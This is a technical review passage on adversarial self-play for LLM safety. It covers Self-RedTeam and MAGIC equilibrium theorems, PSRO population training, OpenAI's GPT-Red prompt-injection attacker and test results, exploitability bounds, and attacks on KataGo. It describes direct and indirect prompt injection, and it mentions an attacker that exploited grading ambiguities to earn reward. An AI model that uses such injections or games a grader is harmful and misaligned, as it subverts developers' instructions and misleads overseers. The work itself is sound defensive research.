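The theorem requires that the attacker be able to send any prompt. In Self-RedTeam's training, the attacker has to rewrite a given seed in at most 2,048 tokens, and half of the seeds go to the defender unchanged. A prompt that doesn't correspond to any seed is therefore outside the game the models play. Because the score is averaged over seeds, a weakness that affects only a few of them also has little effect on it. With 26,000 equally likely seeds, the defender could fail on some rewrite of 1,300 of them, and an attacker that exploited all of these failures would lower the average score by only 0.05 if those seeds had scored 0 before.

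The theorem also requires both players to respond perfectly to each other, and a single reliable attack shows that they don't. If a defender always gives an unsafe answer to one prompt, the attacker could gain at least half a point by sending that prompt, or the defender could by refusing everything. The models that Liu and colleagues trained don't meet this requirement. Their answers in the safety tests were deterministic, so an attack that worked once would work every time, and between 21 and 54 per cent of WildJailbreak's disguised harmful prompts drew harmful answers.

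The theorem guarantees safe answers only if the judge is always right, because it counts an answer as safe whenever the judge scores it at least 0. If the judge mistakes a harmful answer for a helpful one, an equilibrium defender may prefer that answer to a refusal. The judge can also make mistakes because it doesn't see the whole answer. In Liu and colleagues' safety tests, the classifier received only the first 512 tokens of each answer, so it would miss any harmful text after that.

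Finally, the defender must have a safe refusal available for every prompt. This is plausible for most requests, although refusing to help someone in a medical emergency could itself do harm.

### Defenders that answer at random

The full proof in the appendix assumes that the defender always gives the same response to a given prompt. Step 1 depends on this assumption. If the defender answers x₀ unsafely only some of the time, an attacker that repeats x₀ gets an average score above −1, and there may be no contradiction.

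The same comparisons still give a weaker result for random answers. Let m be the highest score that any safe answer can earn, and let p be the chance of an unsafe answer to some prompt x. Suppose the players are at an ε-equilibrium, where neither can gain more than ε by changing strategy.

- The defender could average 0 by refusing everything, so the average score in the game is at least −ε.
- The attacker could send x every time, so the defender's average score on x is at least −2ε.
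- Unsafe answers score −1 and the rest score at most m, so the average score on x is at most −p + (1 − p)m.

Putting the last two lines together gives

p ≤ (m + 2ε) / (1 + m).

The table shows this limit on the chance of an unsafe answer to any one prompt:

| Highest score for a safe answer, m | Exact equilibrium | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 2% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 9% | 11% | 18% |
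| 0.5 | 33% | 35% | 40% |
| 1 | 50% | 51% | 55% |

If the judge gives no credit for helpfulness, m is 0 and the defender is perfectly safe at an exact equilibrium. But if a helpful answer can score 1, the defender may give unsafe answers half the time even at an exact equilibrium.

An example with two prompts reaches that limit. Prompt A is a harmful request to which no answer scores better than a refusal, which scores 0. Prompt B is a question on a sensitive subject, with a safe and helpful answer worth 1. The attacker always sends A, and the defender always refuses it. If the attacker sent B, the defender would give the helpful answer half the time and an unsafe answer the other half, for an average score of 0. This is an exact Nash equilibrium, because the attacker gains nothing by switching to B and the defender gains nothing by improving its answer to a prompt it never receives. If the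 defender were deployed with deterministic decoding, which picks the most likely next token each time, it might answer B unsafely every time.

The guarantee is much stronger on the prompts that the attacker does send. Replacing an unsafe answer with a refusal would raise the defender's score by one point, so at an ε-equilibrium the defender answers at most a fraction ε of these prompts unsafely, whatever the value of m. Liu and colleagues report that the defender's rate of harmless answers settles near 100 per cent, and suggest that training is approaching the safe equilibrium. But they measured that rate on prompts from the training game, where a high rate is the easiest part of equilibrium to achieve, whereas the failures on WildJailbreak came from prompts that the attacker had not written.

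### Subgame-perfect equilibrium

Wen and colleagues noticed that Liu and colleagues' result guarantees safety only on average over the defender's random answers. MAGIC's theorem instead uses subgame-perfect equilibrium, a standard concept for games where players take turns. Each prompt starts a subgame in which only the defender still has to move. The defender must play a best response in every subgame, including those the attacker never chooses. The attacker then picks the prompts that do best against those answers.

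In the two-prompt example, the defender's behaviour on B is no longer acceptable. The helpful answer scores 1 and the unsafe one −1, so a best response to B always gives the helpful answer.

For any prompt, a best response by the defender gives only answers with the highest available score, because any lower-scoring answer would reduce the average. Wen and colleagues assume that every prompt has a refusal or other safe fallback that scores at least 0. The highest available score is therefore at least 0, so every answer the defender gives scores at least 0. MAGIC's theorem defines such answers as safe.

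The theorem would hold for any attacker, or for none, because its definition of equilibrium already includes a defender that answers every prompt as well as possible. The proof only has to show that the best answer is a safe one, which follows from the scoring. The theorem assumes that the difficult part of safety training, finding good answers to prompts that nobody has tried, is already done.

Wen and colleagues also describe Self-RedTeam's game as simultaneous, but its defender reads the prompt before answering, just as MAGIC's does. The order of play is therefore the same for both theorems, but they allow different equilibria.

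The stricter definition also benefits an imperfect defender. If its average score on every prompt is within ε of the best possible, it answers each prompt unsafely with probability at most ε, or 5 per cent for ε = 0.05. But the shortfall has to be small on every prompt. Training measures an average over sampled prompts, and an average shortfall of 0.05 could come from complete failure on a few of them. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that computing an exact subgame-perfect equilibrium is generally intractable for language models.

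### The always-refuse equilibrium

A safe defender can still be useless, because always refusing can be part of a Nash equilibrium in the idealised game, as La Malfa and colleagues show. Suppose the attacker sends only malicious prompts, to which no answer scores more than 0. The defender can't improve on refusal, and the attacker can't lower an always-refusing defender's score below 0, so neither gains by changing strategy.

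An ideal defender, which La Malfa and colleagues call an oracle, refuses malicious prompts and gives the most helpful safe answer to everything else. It also scores 0 against the same attacker and is in equilibrium with it. The two defenders behave identically on every prompt the attacker sends, so training on the score doesn't favor the useful one. La Malfa and colleagues conclude that convergence to a Nash equilibrium doesn't ensure that the model is useful.

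The analysis covers attackers that stay close to a reference attacker which sends malicious prompts. It proves that moving 5 per cent of the attacker's probability to other prompts can raise the defender's best possible score by at most 0.1. A defender that refuses everything therefore has little incentive to change if harmless prompts are rare.

Subgame-perfect equilibrium rules out constant refusal if any prompt has a safe answer that scores above 0, because refusing that prompt is then not a best response. If the judge scores only safety, however, a refusal scores as well as any other safe answer, so constant refusal can still be a subgame-perfect strategy. In the idealised game, giving credit for helpfulness gives the defender a reason to answer, but it also raises m, which weakens the Nash guarantee for a defender that answers at random.

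Too much refusal is also a practical problem. Liu and colleagues found that LLM-LAT, a safety training method that doesn't use this game, removed almost all harmful answers from Llama-3.1-8B. But the share of harmless XSTest requests that the model answered fell from 92.4 to 0.4 per cent.

### How harmless prompts change the result

Half of the seeds in Self-RedTeam's training game are harmless, which stops the attacker from sending only malicious prompts and so removes the always-refuse equilibrium. La Malfa and colleagues leave the seeds out of their model "without loss of generality", but without them the game is different. Their result therefore applies to the game in Liu and colleagues' theorem, but not to the game the models play in training.

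The training rewards also change the safety guarantee. If the harmlessness and refusal parts of the reward are each worth half a point, refusing a harmful prompt or safely answering a harmless one scores 1, and a harmful answer to a harmful prompt scores −1. All other outcomes score 0.

These scores break the theorem's rules that every refusal scores 0 and every harmful answer scores −1, but they lead to a stronger result. Every prompt now has an answer worth 1, so the defender could average 1 against any attacker. At a Nash equilibrium, no prompt can therefore have an average score below 1. Since 1 is also the maximum, the defender must always refuse harmful prompts and answer harmless ones safely, including prompts the attacker never sends.

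The improvement comes from giving the defender the same maximum score on every prompt. In the idealised game, the defender can score 1 for a helpful answer to a harmless prompt but at most 0 on a harmful prompt. The attacker therefore prefers harmful prompts and may have no reason to exploit the defender's mistakes on harmless ones. When the maximum scores are equal, any mistake gives the attacker a reason to switch to the prompt that causes it.

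The guarantee also weakens more gradually away from an exact equilibrium. If neither player can gain more than ε by changing strategy alone, the average score on every prompt is at least 1 − 2ε. On a harmful prompt, a harmful answer scores two points lower than a refusal, so its probability is at most ε. On a harmless prompt, a refusal and a harmful answer each score one point below the maximum, so their combined probability is at most 2ε. This still assumes an attacker that can send any prompt and a judge that is always right, and it leaves out the KL penalty and the extra rewards for formatting and faithful rewriting.

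Liu and colleagues treat the extra rewards as approximate constraints. The attacker must use the right format and remain able to write harmless prompts, while the defender must not refuse harmless requests. They argue that the theorem then applies unchanged, but the proof compares the defender with one that refuses everything, which these constraints forbid. This is easy to repair by comparing the defender with one that refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones safely. An attacker that sends only x₀ might also violate the constraints, so the proof has to treat each seed separately, and the guarantee covers only the prompts that the attacker may write from some seed. For penalties of finite strength, Liu and colleagues cite standard results to argue that the error is bounded, but they don't estimate its size.

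### What does the attacker contribute?

If the best answer to a prompt depends only on the prompt, it isn't obvious why the defender needs an opponent. Paulus and colleagues make this independence explicit for AdvGame. Leaving out the seeds, the defender maximises

the sum over prompts x of ρ(x) · [average of R(x, y) − β · KL(π(· | x) ‖ π_ref(· | x))],

where ρ(x) is the probability that the attacker sends x, R is the defender's reward, and the average is over its answers y. Each bracket contains only the defender's behaviour on one prompt. With a tabular policy, the defender can maximise every bracket separately, and the solution is

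π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(R(x, y)/β).

The attacker doesn't appear in this formula. It determines how much each prompt counts in the sum, but not which answer is best.

The KL penalty keeps even this optimal defender from being perfectly safe. Suppose the reference policy answers a harmful prompt unsafely 70 per cent of the time, and the reward is −1 for an unsafe answer and 0 for any other. The optimal policy then answers unsafely about once in 9,400 attempts if β = 0.1, and 46 per cent of the time if β = 1.

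The game changes which prompts the defender sees but not what it should answer. In the tabular case, exact training against a fixed source of prompts would therefore produce the same defender, provided that the source gave every prompt some probability. Liu and colleagues claim that fixing either player "nullifies the safety guarantee", but for a fixed attacker this is true only if it leaves some prompts out.

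In theory, AdvGame's own attacker does cover every faithful rewrite that the reference attacker might produce. Its KL penalty gives its optimal policy a form like the defender's, so each of these rewrites keeps a positive probability. The defender therefore can't misbehave on any of them without lowering its expected payoff, and the Nash and subgame-perfect equilibria coincide. But a prompt with a probability of 10^−50 will never come up in training, so a real model may never be tested on it, even if the mathematical equilibrium is exact.

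In practice, a learning attacker is useful because it can find failures faster than random sampling. Suppose the defender fails on one in a million prompts from a fixed source. A random sample of 26,000 prompts would have about a 2.6 per cent chance of including one of these failures. An attacker that learned to produce such prompts 1 per cent of the time would produce about 260 in the same number of attempts. However, the attacker has to find a failure, or something close to one, before it can learn to produce more.

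An experiment with MAGIC shows the effect of coverage on harmless requests. Wen and colleagues trained one defender without an attacker or rewritten prompts. It answered only 49.6 per cent of WildJailbreak's disguised harmless requests, compared with 96.8 per cent for the full method. It was slightly safer on the disguised harmful requests, where attacks succeeded 12.7 per cent of the time, compared with 19.8 per cent for the full method. In this case, training on rewritten prompts mainly taught the defender when not to refuse.

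The exception in AdvGame is a prompt that could come from either a harmful or a harmless seed. Suppose it comes from a harmful seed 60 per cent of the time, both kinds of mistake are equally bad, and we ignore the KL penalty. The defender should then treat the prompt as harmful. If the attacker lowers that share to 40 per cent, the defender should help instead. Self-RedTeam largely avoids this problem because its judge labels the rewritten prompt, which the defender can read.

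### Is the approach provably robust?

Natasha Jaques, one of Self-RedTeam's developers, presented the method in *Multi-agent RL for Provably Robust LLM Safety* (Jaques, 2025), a talk published by the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI. She argued that current safety techniques provide no guarantees and that game theory could provide one. The title is stronger than her claim in the talk. She said that the defender is fully safe "if the game converges to the Nash", and described the game as "pointing us in the right direction to a provably safe model". According to the written summary on the same page, the defender has theoretical guarantees for any adversarial prompt, but the summary omits the convergence condition.

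Jaques also suggested that the attacker, forced to keep finding new attacks, would eventually cover the whole space of attacks. The theorem doesn't require or predict this. An equilibrium attacker can send the same prompt forever, as in the example with prompts A and B, as long as no other prompt would work better. Self-RedTeam's attacks were also far from complete coverage. Liu and colleagues calculated that the effective number of tactics in them was 4.6, out of 35 known tactics.

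None of the four papers proves that neural networks converge to the equilibrium in question. Liu and colleagues say in their appendix that the theorem describes a property of an equilibrium and doesn't guarantee reaching one. Wen and colleagues offer alternating training as an approximation. Paulus and colleagues derive training losses to estimate AdvGame's equilibrium, without showing that a network trained on them will reach it. La Malfa and colleagues study which equilibria are possible and how shared weights affect training, but don't prove that separate adapters converge. Tiapkin and colleagues prove a convergence result that covers some parametrised policies, but it concerns the preference game.

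## Does training against a population of opponents add robustness?

In population training, a model faces several opponents, which may be older versions of its current opponent, separately trained models, or both. Published experiments suggest that varied defenders make an attacker more versatile. How much a population adds to the final defender's robustness is still unknown, because the main experiments don't vary the number of opponents while keeping everything else the same.

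### Forgetting, cycling and narrowing

A model that trains only against the newest opponent can forget how to beat older ones, as happened in AlphaStar's simplified setup. If strategies in the game beat each other in a cycle, the model can also keep switching among them without improving. Fictitious self-play can avoid such cycling by training the model against all its past versions, weighted equally or by recency, as *Disc Game Dynamics* (2025) describes.

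Attackers also tend to settle on one style. In *Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2023) cite an earlier attacker that trained against a fixed defender. Of its prompts, 54.7 per cent were about stealing and 23.1 per cent were about killing. A defender that trained on those prompts would see few attacks on other themes.

Liu and colleagues found that attacks stayed varied when the defender learned too, but later experiments suggest that one learning defender may not be enough. Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, trained a 14-billion-parameter attacker with GRPO and measured how much its attacks on the same request differed. The measure was the average distance between the attacks' embeddings, which are numerical representations of a text's meaning. The table gives this distance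 as a fraction of the untrained attacker's:

| Defender | After 12 iterations | After 24 iterations |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Learning | 0.89 | 0.55 |
| Learning, with the attacker's learning rate halved | 1.00 | 0.71 |

Updating the defender delayed the narrowing but did not prevent it. In the last four iterations with a learning defender and the normal learning rate, 83 to 88 per cent of attacks opened with the same four words. Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) also report in *Learning to Attack and Defend* that joint training with GRPO tends to collapse attack diversity, and they warn that this collapse may leave the defender weak against unfamiliar attacks. Two recent techniques for preventing it did not solve the problem.

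Tava's evidence suggests that similar attacks came to dominate probably because the attacker's reward counted only success. In the first half of training, attacks that most resembled an earlier success worked 13 to 14 percentage points more often than other attacks, whether or not the defender was learning. Even a modest advantage can let one kind of attack dominate if every update favours it. Late in the run with a learning defender, attacks with the common opening succeeded 62 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent for all others.

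If this explanation is right, adding defenders helps only when they have different weaknesses, because an attack that works on all of them keeps its advantage no matter how many there are.

Tava ran each setting once and did not test a population. The defender received about 12 gradient steps per update and, in total, roughly a tenth as many as the attacker. A faster-learning defender might have kept the attacks varied for longer. The difference in measures doesn't obviously explain the disagreement with Liu and colleagues. They compared the embeddings of attacks written from 1,000 different seeds, and in Tava's run with a learning defender, attacks on different requests also grew more alike. However, Liu and colleagues also used a different training algorithm and a single model for both roles.

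### PSRO with attackers and defenders

PSRO is a systematic way to decide which old opponents still matter. It grows a set of policies by training each new one against an equilibrium mixture of the existing ones. In red-teaming, it uses a table of every stored attacker's success rate against every stored defender. The table's equilibrium gives a mixture of attackers and a mixture of defenders. Each round adds a new attacker trained against the defender mixture and a new defender trained against the attacker mixture.

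Suppose there are two stored models on each side, with these success rates:

| | Defender 1 | Defender 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker 1 | 60% | 10% |
| Attacker 2 | 20% | 50% |

At equilibrium, the defending side uses each of its models half the time. The attacking side uses attacker 1 for 37.5 per cent of its attacks and attacker 2 for the rest. The overall success rate is 35 per cent, and neither side can improve on it with the models it has.

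Now suppose that training against these mixtures produces an attacker that succeeds half the time against both old defenders, and a defender that holds both old attackers to 12 per cent. The new attacker gains 15 points over the equilibrium and the new defender gains 23. Their sum, 38 points, is a lower bound on the duality gap of the old mixtures, since better responses might exist. A test of the two new models against each other completes the table:

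| | Defender 1 | Defender 2 | Defender 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker 1 | 60% | 10% | 12% |
| Attacker 2 | 20% | 50% | 12% |
| Attacker 3 | 50% | 50% | 30% |

The new equilibrium is attacker 3 against defender 3, and the old models drop out of the mixtures. In the next round, PSRO trains each side against only the newest opponent, as plain self-play would. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026) suggests that equilibrium mixtures often concentrate on the newest strong policy, and that a response trained against such a mixture can be brittle against the rest of the population. The old models are still stored, though, so if defender 4 could no longer resist attacker 1, the table would show it and attacker 1 could return to the mixture.

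PSRO can output a mixture of models instead of a single one. To get the 35 per cent in the first table, a developer would have to keep both defenders and pick one at random for each conversation. This works only if attackers can't tell which defender they face. If they could identify the defender by sending test prompts first, they would use attacker 1 on defender 1 and attacker 2 on defender 2, and succeed 55 per cent of the time. A single defender that learned to resist both attackers would avoid this problem. Such a defender is possible in principle because it reads the prompt before answering.

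### Why the convergence guarantee is empty here

PSRO's convergence guarantee requires exact best responses and, in the worst case, adding every strategy in the game. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^500 possible 100-token prompts, and so at least 10^500 possible attackers, even counting only those that always send the same prompt. There are far more possible defenders, because each one specifies an answer to every prompt. The guarantee therefore has no practical value for a run that adds a few dozen models.

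The best responses are also only approximate, as is usual for PSRO (*Game-Theoretic Co-Evolution for LLM-Based Heuristic Discovery*, 2026). The procedure could therefore stop even when the defenders are not secure, because the newest attacker trained too briefly or settled on the wrong style.

Another obstacle to classical fictitious play is that exact past actions rarely repeat in natural language, so a player can't form beliefs by counting them (*Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation*, 2026). Storing whole models removes the need to count, but it doesn't make the best response easier to find.

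PSRO provides a guarantee for the models in the table, but not for attackers that nobody has trained yet. Against the equilibrium mixture of defenders, no stored attacker or mixture of stored attackers can exceed the equilibrium success rate. This guarantee is subject to sampling error because the success rates are estimates. With 400 attempts per pairing, a measured rate of 35 per cent has a standard error of 2.4 points.

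### The Red Teaming Game

Ma and colleagues applied PSRO directly to language models in 2023. Their Red Teaming Game is a three-round conversation. The first prompt comes from an existing dataset, and the attacker writes the other two after seeing the defender's answers. A toxicity model trained on human safety preferences scores each exchange, giving harmful answers positive scores. The attacker, defender and toxicity model were all versions of the same 3-billion-parameter chat model.

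Their algorithm, the Gamified Red Teaming Solver, follows the PSRO procedure above and uses PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, to train the approximate best responses. Each new attacker starts from the same fine-tuned model. It is trained to maximise

U(attacker, defender mixture) + τ · f(stored attackers plus the new one),

where U is the average payoff and f adds up the distances between all pairs of attackers. Each attacker has a feature vector that summarises the meaning of its past output, and the distances are between these vectors. The coefficient τ sets how much a new attacker gains by differing from the existing ones. The defender's reward is the negative of the attacker's, which keeps the game zero-sum but also rewards the defender when the attacker repeats itself.

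Ma and colleagues report that exploitability, the sum of what each side could gain by switching to a best response, fell from 6.2 to about 0.8 over 15 iterations. It is measured in payoff units, so it isn't comparable with a win rate. They interpret the fall as convergence to an approximate equilibrium. But an exact best response can't be computed in this game, so the reported figure can only be a lower bound on the true exploitability. Part of the fall could have occurred because improvements became harder to find with PPO, not because there were fewer of them.

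The other results show that both the defender and the attacker clearly improved. Harmful answers to the dataset's opening prompts fell from 52 to 1 per cent, although these prompts were also used in training. At the end of training, the attacker still succeeded about 10 per cent of the time in the later rounds. Its success rate against an untrained defender had risen from 40 to 70 per cent.

The paper also includes a convergence theorem based on a generalised form of fictitious play. The theorem assumes that the diversity bonus fades to zero, and it applies to an update that shifts some probability towards each new response. The algorithm instead recomputes the whole mixture from the table, and nothing ensures that PPO's responses are close enough to optimal for the theorem to apply.

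The most informative experiment compares the population with models trained against a single fixed opponent:

| Attacker | Defender | Average toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Trained against the fixed attacker | −9.65 |
| From the population | Trained against the fixed attacker | +7.43 |
| Trained against the fixed defender | Fixed | +10.02 |
| Trained against the fixed defender | From the population | −6.90 |

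The models trained against a fixed opponent beat that opponent easily but lost to models from the population. This is good evidence that a best response to one opponent is exploitable. It doesn't show that storing a population is necessary, because the comparison didn't include a run in which each side trains against the other's latest model. Models trained that way would also face a changing opponent and might do just as well.

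Attackers from the population also produced more varied text than attackers trained against a fixed defender. Ma and colleagues measured variety by the overlap of short word sequences, which can miss some losses of variety. In Tava's experiments, a measure based on three-word sequences barely changed while the distance between embeddings roughly halved.

Ma and colleagues argue that the game needs a population because it contains many cycles. Their evidence is that payoffs varied most in the middle of training, which they link to the "spinning top" hypothesis that complex games have many cycles among moderately skilled strategies and few among the best. However, payoffs can also vary widely without cycles, if some players are stronger than others. When Ma and colleagues played models from different iterations against each other, later attackers tended to succeed more often and later defenders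 tended to be safer, which looks more like steady improvement than cycling.

Little later work seems to train a language model's weights with PSRO. More recent papers use language models in the method in other ways. In *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion* (2025), the strategies are prompts, while in *Code-Space Response Oracles*, a language model writes each new strategy as a program. *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) uses language models to design the learning algorithm itself. These papers can show whether PSRO helps find good prompts or programs, but not whether it makes a language model harder to attack.

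### How GPT-Red trains

OpenAI's GPT-Red is a much larger experiment with a population of opponents. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues describe it in *GPT-Red* (2026) as an attacker that specialises in prompt injection, planting instructions in text that a model will read. A direct injection arrives in the conversation itself and is meant to override higher-priority instructions, such as the developer's. An indirect injection is hidden in outside material, such as a web page, email or file, that the model opens during a task.

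GPT-Red and its defenders train together by reinforcement learning. Each iteration works as follows:

1. Sample a task and a defender, and give the attacker a goal, such as making the defender leak private data.
2. Choose where the attacker may write, typically in a single tool response or a small set of unprotected files.
3. Let the attacker try out drafts on the defender a limited number of times before it submits a final attack.
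4. Check that the attack follows the rules, and give the attacker no reward if it doesn't.
5. Insert the attack and let the defender continue its task from that point.
6. Reward the attacker for achieving its goal and the defender for resisting the attack and completing its task, then update both.

This loop resembles league training more than PSRO because it has no table of results and no equilibrium mixture. The rewards are also usually not zero-sum, because a defender can ignore the attack and still fail its original task, in which case neither side succeeds. An exact equilibrium would therefore not guarantee the defender a fixed payoff against every attacker, and Wallace and colleagues don't claim to have found such an equilibrium.

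GPT-Red has one advantage over the attackers in standard PSRO. It can test a defender before committing to an attack, so it doesn't need a single attack that works well on average across defenders. In the example with two defenders, testing first raised the success rate from 35 to 55 per cent.

OpenAI started GPT-Red from GPT-5.5 and trained it with about as much computing power as it used for the reinforcement learning of a recent GPT-5 production model. Wallace and colleagues describe GPT-Red's opponents both as past OpenAI models up to GPT-5.5 and as defenders that trained at the same time as GPT-Red. Presumably, at least some of the defenders started as past models and kept training.

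### One defender or many?

In preliminary runs with a single defender, the attacker often ended up using only a narrow class of attacks. Wallace and colleagues found that using more defenders, especially ones that resisted different kinds of attack, encouraged the attacker to search for weaknesses specific to each defender.

They illustrate this with an early run against nine frozen defenders. After training, they tried the attacks found against each defender on the other eight. The attacks did not always transfer, so the attacker must have adapted them to their targets. This fits the conclusion from Tava's results that a population helps only if its members have different weaknesses.

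However, the test measures how specialised the attacks were, not how robust the defenders became, because the nine defenders were frozen. The paper describes the collapse with a single defender but reports no measurements of it. It also doesn't compare a defender trained on attacks from a single-defender run with one trained on attacks from a multi-defender run, which would be the direct test of whether the population adds robustness.

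A population of attackers may also matter. Several of OpenAI's test sets come from attacker runs that each specialised in one type of attack, so some of the variety of attacks comes from combining runs. One attacker specialised in exploiting ambiguities in the task or its grading program. Such attacks can earn a reward without revealing a serious weakness in the defender.

Forgetting seems to have been less of a problem than narrowing. In smaller experiments on conflicting instructions, Wallace and colleagues tested saved versions of the attacker against earlier and later versions of the defender. With few exceptions, later attackers did better against every version. They contrast this with training the attacker alone, which made it better against the defender it trained on but worse against others.

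In the same experiments, defenders trained against a learning attacker became robust faster, and ended up more robust, than defenders trained against a prompted model with fixed weights. This held even when the fixed attacker could test and revise its drafts. But the comparison didn't vary the number of opponents, so the gain can't be credited to training against a population.

### How robust is GPT-5.6?

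OpenAI used GPT-Red to generate training attacks for GPT-5.6. In a replica of a 2025 prompt injection competition, GPT-Red found successful attacks on GPT-5.1 in 84 per cent of scenarios, compared with 13 per cent for human red-teamers, according to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026). Part of this lead came from GPT-Red's ability to query the defender. As an attacker, GPT-5.5 roughly matched the humans when it had to write a single attack, and improved considerably with query access. GPT-Red, which had trained with such access, did better still.

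The results for GPT-5.6 depend strongly on the test:

| Test | Attacks | Result for GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out indirect injections, including an entire domain left out of training | Stored | Resisted between just over 50% and 89%, depending on the set |
| Replica of the 2025 competition | GPT-Red attacks live, with query access | Under 4% of attempts succeeded |
| Human attacks from the 2025 competition | Stored | None succeeded, after correction of one grading error |
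| A class of direct injection discovered by an early GPT-Red | Stored | Resisted 95.9%, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1 |
| GPT-Red's direct injections overall | Written by GPT-Red | 0.05% succeeded |

The improvement is large, and OpenAI reports that it did not reduce the model's general abilities or make it refuse legitimate requests more often. OpenAI made these measurements itself, mostly on internal tests. The tests of the model alone leave out the safeguards in OpenAI's products, so a deployed system may be harder to attack than they suggest.

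Failure rates also varied between attacks. GPT-5.6 failed on 4.1 per cent of the stored attacks in one class, about 80 times the overall rate for direct injections. Stored indirect attacks were harder to resist than live ones because OpenAI had ranked GPT-Red's attacks by success rate, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for testing. Grading errors also make a perfect score impossible on some sets.

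The figure of under 4 per cent is an average over attempts, while the 84 per cent for GPT-5.1 is a share of scenarios, so the two aren't directly comparable. If every attempt had an independent 4 per cent chance of success, an attacker who made 25 attempts would have a 64 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and the successes may be concentrated in a few vulnerable scenarios.

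The order of training is a more basic limitation. GPT-Red finished training before GPT-5.6 trained on its attacks, so the defender trained last. GPT-Red can still revise its attacks when it queries GPT-5.6, which makes the live test partly adaptive, but its weights were not updated against GPT-5.6. In PSRO terms, the result adds one entry to the payoff table, measured after the defender's response but before the attacker's next one. The comparison with earlier models also favors GPT-5.6, because GPT-Red had trained against past models, including GPT-5.5.

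Training OpenAI's models against one generation of attackers made them more resistant to the next, but not secure. The company had used attacks from GPT-Red's precursors to train its production models since GPT-5.2, according to Wallace and colleagues, or since GPT-5.3, according to OpenAI. GPT-Red still found working attacks against every earlier model in the GPT-5 series, though its success rate fell with each release.

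Neither the paper nor the announcement reports an attacker trained against GPT-5.6. Wallace and colleagues plan to continue the cycle and expect more robust defenders to provide a better training signal for stronger attackers. If they are right, the next attacker should succeed against GPT-5.6 more often than GPT-Red does.

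## How can the exploitability of a trained model be measured?

Nobody can compute an exact best response to a language model, so testers train an opponent against the finished model to get a lower bound on its exploitability. How close this bound is to the true value depends on how good the opponent is.

### How far a trained opponent can fall short

Timbers and colleagues describe computing exact exploitability as barely feasible for heads-up limit Texas hold'em, which has about 10^14 decision points. The number of possible prompts to a language model is far larger.

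Their alternative freezes the player under test. The opponent then faces an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, because nothing else in the game is learning. The opponent trains a neural network and searches ahead before each move, using the frozen player's policy to predict the replies.

To check the method, they ran it on three crude strategies for a simplified form of no-limit hold'em, where the exact answer is known. They compared it with local best response, an older method that combines a short search with a hand-written rule about poker. The figures are in big blinds (the larger forced bet) per game, added over both seats:

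| Strategy under test | Exact value | Trained opponent | Local best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always fold | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Always call | 2.33 | 1.61 | 2.31 |
| Play at random | 8.80 | 8.71 | 5.69 |

Each method missed about a third of the exploitability of one strategy and found nearly all of it for the others. Both methods give lower bounds on exploitability, so a tester can run several methods and keep the highest result.

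Training the opponent can also fail completely. The opponent learned to beat an AlphaZero-style chess program that had trained for 50,000 steps, but not one that had trained for 100,000 or more. The program was still beatable, since it could not defeat the standard chess program Stockfish above level 5. Timbers and colleagues suspect that their opponent never won a game early on and so had nothing to learn from. An attacker that fails at first against a well-defended language model has the same problem.

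A strong opponent can miss weaknesses that an opponent trained to exploit the model would find. In Leduc poker, a player very close to equilibrium won only 30 per cent of what a best response would have won against a badly trained agent. Equilibrium play protects a player from losing, but it isn't designed to exploit the other side's mistakes. A defender that holds up against the best available general-purpose model may therefore still be easy to break for an attacker trained specifically against it.

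The safety theorems' limit on unsafe answers at an ε-equilibrium requires an upper bound on ε, but training an opponent gives only a lower bound.

### What a certified upper bound covers

An upper bound requires a proof that covers every opponent in some set, including those nobody has trained. The simplest proof is to try every opponent in the set. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^10 ways to add two tokens to a request and 10^15 ways to add three. At a million answers per second, a tester would need just under three hours to check every two-token addition and about 32 years to check every three-token addition.

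A filtering method called erase-and-check avoids this enumeration. The filter checks the whole prompt and every version with up to, say, 20 tokens removed from the end, and it blocks the prompt if it classifies any version as harmful. If an attacker adds 20 tokens or fewer to the end of a harmful request, one of those versions is the original request, so the filter blocks the altered prompt whenever it would have blocked the original. This holds for every ending of up to 20 tokens, but not for reworded requests, which the attackers in Self-RedTeam, AdvGame and MAGIC produce. Checking 21 versions instead of one also gives the filter more chances to block a harmless prompt by mistake.

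In the preference game with a KL penalty, sampling can provide an upper bound, because the best response to a frozen policy π has a known formula. For a single prompt, that response's win rate after both players have paid their penalties is

τ · log(average of exp(P(y ≻ π)/τ)) + τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where the average is over answers y from the reference policy. A tester can estimate this without training a rival. With τ = 0.1, every term in the average lies between 1 and about 22,000, so Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the true average can exceed the sample average.

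Suppose the frozen policy is the reference policy and every sampled answer wins half the time. With 10,000 samples, the exploitability in the regularised game is then at most about 0.10, with 95 per cent confidence. A million samples lower this bound to about 0.02. But with τ = 0.01, a bound of 0.05 would require about 2 × 10^39 samples, because a single very rare answer could dominate the average. The bound also excludes any gain that the KL penalty cancels out, so a rival not subject to the penalty could win more.

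### Evidence from Go

Experiments in Go show how much a weak test of exploitability can miss. KataGo, an open-source program trained by self-play, is far stronger than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained attackers against frozen copies of KataGo. Each attacker's search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. They started with old, weak versions of KataGo so that the attackers could win some games early. They then moved to newer versions, and later let KataGo search more before each move.

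The first attacker won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo playing without search, after 20.4 GPU-days of training, or 0.13 per cent of the compute used to train KataGo. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing in those positions, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

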